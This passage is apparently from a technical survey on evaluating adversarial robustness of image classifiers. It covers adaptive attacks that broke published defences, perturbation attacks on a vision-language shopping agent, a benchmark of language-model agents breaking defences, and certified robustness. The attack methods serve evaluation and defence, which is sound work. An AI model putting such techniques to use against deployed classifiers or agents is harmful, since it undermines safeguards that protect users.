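Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although almost all had passed some adaptive test.

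The successful attacks used no new techniques, and all were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without considering whether it suited theirs. Others had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to a wrong label.

An evaluation's own results can show that it is unreliable, as they did for a defence based on error-correcting codes. The defence gives each class a row of binary digits, trains a separate network to predict each digit, and picks the class whose row best fits the predictions. The defenders reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so the 10% limit described earlier applies, and the second figure is far above it. The defenders had taken the fall in accuracy as the budget grew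 as proof that they weren't masking gradients.

The program was at fault because it took logarithms and exponentials of the same numbers several times in a row, and the rounding errors ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues brought accuracy below 20% by removing the unnecessary operations and using the margin loss. They brought it below 5% by aiming the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each.

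Another defence changed the loss used in training. Its network turns a picture into a list of numbers g(x) and returns the class t whose fixed centre μ_t is closest. The defenders had converted the distances into scores and attacked those with cross-entropy. But the highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the loss saturated as it had with distillation. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The better attack ignored the scores and moved the picture's numbers straight towards a wrong centre, by minimising

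‖g(x + δ) − μ_t‖²

for each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

K-winners-take-all is designed to mask gradients. In each layer, only the k largest values survive and the rest become zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values survive, so the loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the plateau the picture is on. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient at 20,000 random points around the picture at each of 100 steps. Under this attack, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

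That attack computes two million gradients per picture, but Athalye and colleagues reject the idea that a classifier is more robust because attacking it takes longer.

Complicated defences can have a simple weak point. One classifier scored each class by combining four quantities from three networks, with random draws throughout. In the defenders' tests on CIFAR-10, even perturbations of 25/255 did not reduce its accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four quantities differed much between classes. They used PGD to attack that quantity alone, averaging over 100 random draws, and reduced accuracy to below 5%.

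One defence compressed pictures to remove large changes to a few pixels, but it had never been tested against an attack on the compression and the classifier together. Its claimed accuracy on handwritten digits was over 75% with 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. An existing attack, run through both parts, succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

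These results show that an adaptive test run by the defenders, and accepted by reviewers, is weak evidence of robustness. They don't show that every defence fails, since Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas rather than at random. Proper tests might still show that some of the techniques help. The pattern has continued, however. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, combines a network's internal readings of a picture at several resolutions, and an adaptive attack broke it within months.

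### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification is harder to evaluate because it combines all the obstacles. The defender adds random noise to the input image to mask the attacker's perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. Denoising may take hundreds of passes through a large network. An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to work backwards through all of them and average over the noise.

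In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim re-examined such purifiers with attacks suited to them and found them less robust than reported. DiffBreak (2025) tested them with a majority vote over several cleaned copies, so that one bad random cleaning does not decide the answer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to AI agents that read web pages as images.

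Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from five photographs on a shop page. The attacker wanted it to pick a specific wrong product and could perturb that product's photograph by up to 64/255. This is eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but two people who checked the photographs could still recognise the products. A grey-box attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, while an adaptive attacker knew both and computed perturbations through the defence, using BPDA for the rounding in JPEG compression. The table gives the share of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

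| Defence | Grey-box attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness of JPEG compression came from the attacker not knowing about it. An earlier test that Lin and colleagues cite found the same at a different compression setting. JPEG cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an attack computed through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

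The diffusion purifiers kept much more accuracy, but their figures are less certain. The 57.5% comes from 60 pages, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 45% and 70%. Lin and colleagues also tested a longer attack on 20 pages. Tripling the number of steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the purifier with a fixed noise level and by 2.5 for Divide-and-Conquer. On ten pages, a budget of 128/255 still left accuracies of 35% and 30%. An attacker who can change every value by half its range should do better, so a stronger attack would probably lower the figures in the table. Lin and colleagues describe those figures as upper bounds.

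### Corrections on the public ranking

The most revealing entries on RobustBench are defences that add a component to a network already on the list, because they can be compared with the original network. MeanSparse flattens small deviations in a trained network's internal values. The neural-ODE defence adds a block whose values change according to an equation until they settle near a stable point, and this settling is supposed to absorb small perturbations.

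| Defence | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, the defence improved accuracy under AutoAttack, but a better attack reduced its accuracy below that of the network it was supposed to improve. For MeanSparse, the better attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, adding perturbations transferred from the original network was enough. Transfer attacks are often weak, but here the original network was almost the same as the target. The first MeanSparse result is only 0.61 points below its baseline, so it may be fairer to say that the addition made no difference there. The other two results are more than two points below their baselines.

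The designers of another defense on the list, a k-winners-take-all network, reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Croce and colleagues became suspicious because the gradient-free Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. When they gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

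Warnings can be automated, but Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot, because each defence needs its own analysis. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, begins to test that view by measuring how many published defences a language model can break without human help. The agents tested at its release broke most of the simplified defences written as exercises, but only a minority of the real ones. Even this limited success is a concern for defenders who rely on new attacks requiring expert labour, because the models available to attackers keep improving.

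### Where stronger attacks change little

The measured robustness of plain adversarial training has held up under all of these tests. Since Mądry's group measured its network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, improved attacks have lowered the figure by less than two points. Croce and colleagues report that the best attack on that network lowers its accuracy by 0.03 points more than the second best. Several other adversarially trained networks on RobustBench have been tested with both AutoAttack and a further attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The further attack lowered their robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points, from 58.63% to 58.50%.

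One exception is the CIFAR-10 network that an outside evaluator attacked with 1,000 restarts. It lost more than four points on a sample, and its score on the ranking is 54.92%. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that even a plain network's score is a few points too high, though this is far less than the drop for a defence whose score fell from 50% to 0.16%.

The difference is probably due to how adversarial training changes the network. Rahmati and colleagues found that it tends to make a network's scores closer to linear around each picture, which makes the gradient more useful to an attacker. When PGD fails on such a network, the gradient it followed was usually informative. A white-box attacker nearly always succeeds against most of the defences in this section that obstruct the gradient, but not against these adversarially trained classifiers within the tested budget.

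### Warning signs

The first five signs below come from Athalye and his co-authors, and the others come from the cases above. Any of these signs, if unexplained, is a reason to distrust a robust accuracy.

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than PGD with many steps.
- An attack without gradients, or one transferred from another network, succeeds more often than the white-box attack.
- Accuracy stays above the level of guessing when the budget is large enough to erase the picture.
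- Accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows.
- Trying 100,000 or more random perturbations within the budget finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- The attack took only 10 to 40 steps or used a single start, and nobody checked whether more would help.
- The defence is random, and the attack averaged over only a few draws.
- The defenders used a standard attack, or one designed for a different defence.
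- A component added to a robust network raises its score, and nobody has tried perturbations computed on the network without it.
- The defence beats the best adversarially trained networks without training on perturbed pictures.

The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that the measured robustness is real. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in one of the evaluations they later overturned, partly because it reported so few figures.

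The list can be used to check a recent claim. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which would exceed the 73.71% of Bartoldson's network. The classifier never trains on perturbed pictures. Its internal values behave like coupled oscillators that start from random positions and synchronize over several rounds.

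The evaluation is more careful than many of those above. Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers and averaged over 20 draws. They also tested against PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts, Square Attack, and perturbations transferred from a ResNet-50.

Several signs remain, however, that the measured robustness may not be real. The classifier is random and repeats its calculations, and it beats the best adversarially trained network. The main test suite contains only standard attacks. The PGD runs averaged over only five draws, and poor transfer between a ResNet-50 and a network of oscillators would not be surprising because they differ so much. The 71.29% figure for an earlier diffusion purifier is also generous, since attacks designed for such purifiers have lowered their reported robustness.

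Habibi and colleagues found that the robustness drops sharply when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two, although clean accuracy improves. They take this as evidence that particular dynamics produce the robustness. The drop is equally consistent with those dynamics making the gradient less useful to the attacker. An attack built for the oscillators could show which explanation is right, for example by averaging gradients over many starting positions and many nearby images, as the attack on k-winners-take-all did. Until the oscillator classifier has withstood such an attack, a defender has better grounds for relying on the 73.71% than on this classifier's measured robustness.

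## Trying larger and different perturbations

A robust accuracy that holds up against the strongest known attacks still applies to only one norm and one perturbation budget, usually ℓ∞ and 8/255. Unless something in the situation enforces these limits, an attacker can use a larger perturbation or a different kind, so the evaluator needs to know how quickly accuracy falls in either case.

### Accuracy as the budget grows

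A robustness curve plots a classifier's accuracy against the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues drew these curves for eight CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet classifiers, under targeted and untargeted attacks. The accuracy at a given budget is the share of images on which the attack needs a larger budget to succeed. Accuracy therefore falls to 50% at the median, across images, of the smallest budget that succeeds.

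The table gives three points on the curves of three CIFAR-10 networks, under an untargeted 20-step attack that is almost the same as PGD.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Budget at which accuracy is 50% | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6% | 0.5/255 | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 7.7/255 | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 9.4/255 | 56.8% |

Adversarial training makes the median perturbation more than ten times as large, but it is still under 4% of the range of a pixel value. As the budget grows further, the accuracy of all eight CIFAR-10 networks drops to zero. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports the same smooth fall to zero for networks made robust by penalizing large gradients. True accuracy is somewhat lower than the measured curves show, because 20 steps of a single attack find fewer adversarial examples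 than AutoAttack does.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) report several results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at 8/255. They used the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results, and the final one is for an attacker who tries five independent pictures that the network would otherwise label correctly.

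| Budget | Accuracy | Correct pictures flipped | Chance that at least one of five works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 43.6% | 20% | 67% |
| 4/255 | 33.8% | 38% | 91% |
| 8/255 | 18.4% | 66% | 99.6% |

An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% to 0.0% by the time the budget reaches 4/255. The robust network therefore does resist small perturbations, but each doubling of the budget nearly doubles the share of pictures whose predicted label an attacker can change.

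A curve of accuracy against perturbation budget can also suggest that an attack is weak, if accuracy barely falls as the budget grows. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran ordinary PGD against DINOv2, a large vision model with no adversarial training, its accuracy was 16.7% at 2/255, 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. The Auto-PGD attacks reduced it to 0.0% at all three budgets.

A classifier that is more robust than another at one budget may be less robust at a different budget. Dong and colleagues found that the TRADES network beat the network from Mądry's group at 0.05 (about 13/255) but lost to it at 0.15 (about 38/255). They advise against judging a defence by a single budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) compared many defences beyond the budgets that AutoAttack normally uses and also found pairs whose order reverses, but only one of these pairs was under the ℓ∞ norm. The ranking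 at 8/255 is therefore usually a fair guide to the ranking at larger ℓ∞ budgets, though it doesn't show how much accuracy is left there.

Researchers still seldom report the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports it, but *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a single test at 8/255 as typical. The latter paper tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, which gives more information about weak attackers but doesn't cover attackers who exceed the usual limit.

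### Changing the norm

A classifier can be robust in one norm and fragile in another. For a linear classifier, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε does best by moving the picture directly against the weights, which lowers the gap between two classes by

ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₀₇₂²)

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker lowers the gap by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Suppose two classifiers both have a gap of 0.5 on some picture. One has 3,072 weights of size 0.004, spread evenly over the picture. The other has 12 weights of size 1, all on four pixels, and its other weights are zero.

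| | Even weights | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights' sizes | 12.3 | 12 |
| Root of the summed squares | 0.22 | 3.46 |
| ℓ∞ budget needed | 10.4/255 | 10.6/255 |
| ℓ2 budget needed | 2.26 | 0.14 |

An ℓ2 attacker can fool the four-pixel classifier by changing each of its four pixels by 11 levels, a perturbation about one-sixteenth as large as the evenly weighted classifier requires. An ℓ∞ test would still rate the four-pixel classifier as slightly more robust. Against the evenly weighted classifier, completely repainting any four pixels lowers the gap by at most 0.048, about a tenth of what the attacker needs.

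Training against both kinds of perturbation is the obvious remedy, but defending against one can leave the classifier vulnerable to the other. In an artificial problem that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used to study how robustness can reduce accuracy, one input value matches the class (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 100 others give weak hints. An attacker who may change every value by 0.6 can reverse all the hints, so the classifier should rely on the strong value. But an attacker who may change any single value by 2 can reverse the strong value, so the classifier should then rely on the hints, which would still give the right answer 99.7% of the time.

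No classifier can do well against both attacks. An input with a strong value of +1 and hints that point to −1 could come from class +1 after the attack on the hints, or from class −1 after the attack on the strong value. The classifier can't tell these cases apart, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 105%, and an attacker who can choose between them can keep the classifier's accuracy to at most 52.5%.

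Photographs give a classifier more clues than this, and robustness to one norm partly carries over to others. Dong and colleagues found that networks adversarially trained for ℓ∞ also resisted ℓ2 attacks better than the other defences they tested. But Kaufmann and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2019 one by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, in which robustness against one attacker did not generalise to others.

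How far robustness carries over depends on the training budget. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasing ℓ∞ budgets. They scored each network against each attack at six strengths. A score of 100 means that the network's accuracy matches the best achieved by adversarial training against that same attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks not used in training, including warping and artificial fog.

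| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Training for ℓ∞ helps against all the attacks up to a budget of 4/255. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the ℓ∞ score keeps rising while the other scores fall, which suggests that the network is fitting one kind of perturbation at the expense of the rest. Raising the ℓ∞ training budget is therefore not enough for a defender who worries about larger perturbations. Training for ℓ2 generalised better, scoring up to 50.7 on the six other attacks and still 79.6 on ℓ∞.

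### Distortions that no norm describes well

Some changes that people hardly notice are large in every norm. Darkening a photograph by a fifth moves a white pixel from 255 to 204, a change of 51. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel changes values by up to 255 where black meets white. A sticker of 50 × 50 pixels covers only 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph, but the attacker can set every value inside it freely. Kang and colleagues mention earlier attacks of this kind, which used patches on stop signs and modified glasses frames.

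To test such changes, Kaufmann and colleagues built attacks that alter a picture through a set of controls instead of pixel by pixel. One attack draws snow and lets PGD adjust the brightness of each flake. Another, called Kaleidoscope, lays coloured polygons over the picture and adjusts their colours and edges. If A(x, δ) is picture x with the controls set to δ, the attacker may use any picture in the set

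S_x = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The budget ε now limits the controls, so the pixels can change a lot. The main benchmark has eight such attacks: snow, polygons, warping, blocky pixels, shifted colour channels, wood-like rings, striped noise and changes to the compressed form of a JPEG file. The attacker has full access to the network, but the defender may not train on any of the eight.

| ImageNet network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | Average of eight distortions | Most damaging distortion |
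|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained for ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained for ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained for ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training also helps against kinds of perturbation not used in training, raising ResNet-50's average accuracy on the distortions from 1.6% to 10.0%. But the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 still loses 82% of its correct answers to the average distortion, compared with 29% to the ℓ∞ attack. A network's ℓ∞ accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how it compares with others on the distortions. The last network in the table has no ℓ∞ robustness, yet it does nearly as well against the distortions as an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, probably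 because it is larger and was trained on more pictures.

The averages also overstate these networks' robustness, because an attacker can choose the most effective distortion. Coloured polygons alone reduce accuracy to 0.7% for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 and 2.5% for the adversarially trained ConvNeXt, so an attacker who can use them succeeds on about 97% to 99% of the pictures these networks otherwise label correctly. Miller and colleagues' premise that a white-box attacker nearly always succeeds is accurate here, though it failed for one picture at a budget of 8/255.

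Much of this success comes from the attacker's knowledge of the model. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy on average when the same controls were set at random, but only 1.6% when the attack optimised them. In another comparison, accuracy was 74.1% when the attacker tried 1,000 random settings per picture and 7.2% when the attacker followed the gradient.

DINOv2 has the highest average in the main comparison, 27.7%, but a stronger search over the distortions' controls might lower it. The distortions rely on PGD, which greatly overstated the same model's accuracy in the ℓ∞ test. Testing only weak distortions can also mislead. One of Kang and colleagues' ℓ2-trained networks seemed to withstand warping at small strengths, but larger strengths showed that its robustness did not transfer.

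More varied training improves the averages. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues report an average of 39.8% for a network trained for ℓ∞ at 8/255 and 51.1% for one trained on perturbations in several norms that a second network generated. PixMix, a method that varies the appearance of training pictures, raised the average of a different ℓ∞-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4% and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

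These gains don't stop an attacker who can choose whichever method works best. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, including recolouring and spatial changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 combinations. The range of strengths may partly explain this result, since a strong enough attack defeats any classifier.

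### Whether a large perturbation gives itself away

Human observers hinder an attacker who uses a large perturbation only if they notice something is wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues had four paid raters label each distorted picture and took the majority vote. Raters could also mark a picture as too corrupted to label.

People labelled 91.2% of the distorted pictures correctly and marked 4.5% as corrupted or ambiguous, compared with 95.4% and 4.2% of the untouched ones. They labelled 93.0% correctly when the distortion was the polygons that defeated the robust networks. Only the attack that shifts colour channels caused much trouble, with 80.2% correct and 16.0% marked as corrupted. A reviewer who compared a distorted picture with the classifier's answer would therefore usually notice if the answer was wrong. The study doesn't show how often people would suspect tampering without seeing the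 classifier's answer, because it didn't ask them and it told them to avoid the "corrupted" option unless they needed it.

Perturbations computed against a robust network can affect people quite differently. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used PGD to perturb animal photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Some attacks pushed the picture away from its category, and others towards a chosen one.

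The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of the nine categories. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the study allowed perturbations of size up to 50, but its main results use 30 or less. A perturbation of 30 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph would change every value by about 20 levels out of 255. According to Gaziv and colleagues, attack studies typically stay at or below 3, while two natural photographs are about 130 apart.

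Random noise of size 30 had almost no effect on people's answers. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the supplement to the study, reports an error rate of 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% without it. Perturbations of the same size computed on the ordinary network also had little effect. But with perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

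In the targeted version, people chose the attacker's category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, had no effect. With photographs from the internet and social media, people chose the attacker's category 55% of the time. At a budget of 20, the untargeted effect was about as strong after 0.8 seconds of viewing as after 0.2.

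This is probably because a network trained to ignore faint patterns relies more on conspicuous shapes and textures, which people also use, so an attack has to alter those. Other researchers had already noticed the resemblance by eye. Gaziv and colleagues cite earlier work that includes *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, a 2019 paper by Shibani Santurkar and others. The match is incomplete, because people typically needed about twice as much perturbation as an adversarially trained network did.

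A visible change need not look like tampering. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat, a reviewer may also see a cat and approve the label. Making the classifier more robust can therefore weaken the human check, because it pushes the attacker towards changes that also convince people. An attacker who expects a reviewer would do better with such a change than with coloured polygons, which leave the dog plainly visible.

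However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about reviewers. Participants had to choose one of nine animals and couldn't answer that the picture looked altered. A trained analyst with a minute to look might notice odd textures that people miss at a glance. Gaziv and colleagues also found much weaker targeted effects when the guiding network was trained against ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 perturbations, and most leading CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

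Whether the attacker gains anything depends on what the label is supposed to describe. Someone posting a banned picture gains nothing if viewers see something harmless, but a label on a medical scan describes the patient. If an attacker alters an ill patient's scan so that it looks healthy to both the classifier and the doctor, the label is still wrong, and the doctor's agreement makes the mistake harder to discover.

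### When the true class changes and the answer does not

A classifier can also be too insensitive. Robust training rewards a network for giving the same answer for every change within the budget, even one that alters what the picture shows. For example, turning six black pixels white can add a short horizontal stroke to the top of a handwritten 1 from MNIST, and most people would then read it as a 7. The ℓ2 size of this change is √6, or about 2.45. A network that keeps its answer for every change up to 2.5 must still answer "1", so its robustness causes the error.

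Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that alters the true class of picture x. If a classifier gives the same answer for all changes up to some size larger than d(x), it will be wrong on some of the changed pictures, so its robustness at x should not exceed d(x). Because d(x) varies from picture to picture, a single limit on perturbation size for the whole collection will be too small for some pictures and too large for others.

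Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, say the main difficulty in training for larger budgets is that some perturbations change the class a person would see. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, training the network to keep the original label for every perturbed picture therefore teaches it some wrong answers. Their method instead tries to match the network's answer to what a person would say about the perturbed picture. They report better robustness than earlier defences at 16/255 and also at 8/255, where human raters in Bartoldson's study found pictures that no longer fit their labels.

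Robust accuracy cannot reveal that a classifier is too insensitive to changes, because the test counts an unchanged answer as correct. An attacker could exploit this insensitivity by altering an allowed picture just enough for viewers to recognise something banned, relying on the moderation classifier's robustness to changes of that size. Gaziv and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Tramèr, Behrmann and others, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, among the known exceptions to the assumption that small changes don't alter human judgement.

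To find such errors, an evaluator has to search for the smallest change that alters the true class but not the classifier's answer. Only people can confirm the result, so this test is slower and more expensive than AutoAttack. A rough version is to collect pairs of similar inputs with different true classes, measure the distance between the inputs in each pair, and keep the perturbation budget used in training below half the smallest distance that matters.

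### Inputs that nobody looks at

A program file has no appearance to preserve, and the size of a change is almost no guide to its effect. Its bytes are codes, not quantities like brightness. On the processors in most desktop computers, a byte of 116 can mean "jump if equal" and a byte of 117 "jump if not equal", so a change of 1 can reverse a decision in the program. But compiling the same source code with a different compiler can change most of the bytes without changing what the program does.

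The attacker's real limit is that the altered file must still run and do its damage. An evaluator can express this with the same kind of set S_x that Kaufmann and colleagues use for distorted pictures. Here S_x would contain every working file with the same harmful behaviour as file x, however different the bytes. Listing that set is much harder than writing down a norm, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. In practice the evaluator picks a range of permitted edits and checks that each altered file still works.

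A norm-based test can overestimate or underestimate how robust a malware scanner is. Many scanners convert a file into a list of features, such as its size and the system functions it calls. An attack that changes these features freely may produce a combination that no working program has, so the test reports a weakness the attacker cannot use. The test also leaves out edits that change many features at once but keep the program's behaviour, and the scanner may be weaker against these than its robust accuracy suggests.

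Restricting how a classifier scores files can also protect it against changes of any size. Suppose a scanner adds points for suspicious features and never subtracts any, and an attacker can add material to a file but cannot remove the features that do the damage. The score can't fall however much he adds, so a file above the threshold stays above it, even if he knows every weight and nobody is monitoring him. But the scanner has to ignore all evidence that a file is harmless, which raises the number of false alarms. The protection also fails if the attacker can cause the same damage with features that earn no points.

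## Asking for a proof instead of a test

When an attack on a picture fails, the classifier may be robust on that picture, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. A certificate settles the question for one input by proving that no perturbation below a stated size changes the classifier's answer. Because the proof covers every perturbation below that size, it holds however much the attacker knows and however long he searches. If a picture is correctly classified and has a certificate, robust classification protects it even against a white-box attacker, up to the certified size.

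For a linear classifier, the earlier formulas are already certificates, because they give the exact budget an attacker needs. A deep network has no such formula, but a proof needs only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest boundary. Researchers often report this bound as a certified radius, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines as the largest radius within which the prediction provably stays the same.

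Some methods are exact and always determine whether a harmful perturbation exists within a given radius. Others are conservative and may fail to certify a picture that is robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that nobody had yet made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, so larger networks needed conservative ones.

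Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. It can underestimate the true robust accuracy if the certification method is conservative. Accuracy measured under an attack can overestimate it if the attack is weak, so the true value lies between the two.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues obtain certificates by taking a vote among a network's predictions on noisy copies of a picture. The following procedure uses pixel values from 0 to 1.

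1. Make 100 copies of the picture and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Run the network on the copies and note the most common label, say "cat".
3. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network labels "cat".
4. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label "cat". Choose the bound so that it is too high at most once in 1,000 times.
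5. If p is above one half, return "cat" and the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof considers what a perturbation δ does to the cloud of noisy copies. It moves the centre of the cloud by ‖δ‖₂, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The worst case for the defender is a network whose errors all lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the probability of "cat" is then

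Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

With the same σ and p, a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.75, and one of size 0.64 lowers it to one half, where "cat" loses its majority. For every other network, the probability stays at least this high. The proof assumes nothing about the network's design, so it applies to very large networks and doesn't depend on gradients being hard to use. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from the vote probabilities alone.

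On a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 2.9/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.5, certifying that radius requires a p of 0.99975, so only about ten of the 100,000 copies may get another label. At σ = 1, a p of 0.96 is enough, but the noise is as large as the full range of a pixel value and hides much of a small picture.

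### Time, chance and abstention

Certifying one picture took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a graphics card of the time. Using fewer copies is faster but gives a weaker certificate. If 90% of the copies get the label "cat", 100,000 copies certify a radius of 0.63, while 100 copies certify a little under 0.4. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of about 3.8σ.

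A system that needs the label but not the radius can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. Its method calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near the picture. Anyone relying on the speed-up should check that this approximation can't overstate the radius.

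Each certificate from smoothing has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a test set of 10,000 pictures could produce up to ten false certificates on average. This chance comes from the random noise, so the defender has to draw the noise after the attacker has fixed the picture. An attacker who could predict the noise could design a picture for those particular noisy copies, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

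Within the radius, an attacker can still force the classifier to abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. This helps a spammer if the filter delivers every message it can't label, but it doesn't help a stranger open a door if the lock stays shut when the classifier abstains.

### Bound propagation

Smoothing gives ℓ2 certificates, while the usual budget of 8/255 is in the ℓ∞ norm. Bound propagation can handle that norm directly. It starts with an interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for each input value, calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could take, and continues layer by layer to the scores. If the lowest possible score for "cat" exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the picture has a certificate.

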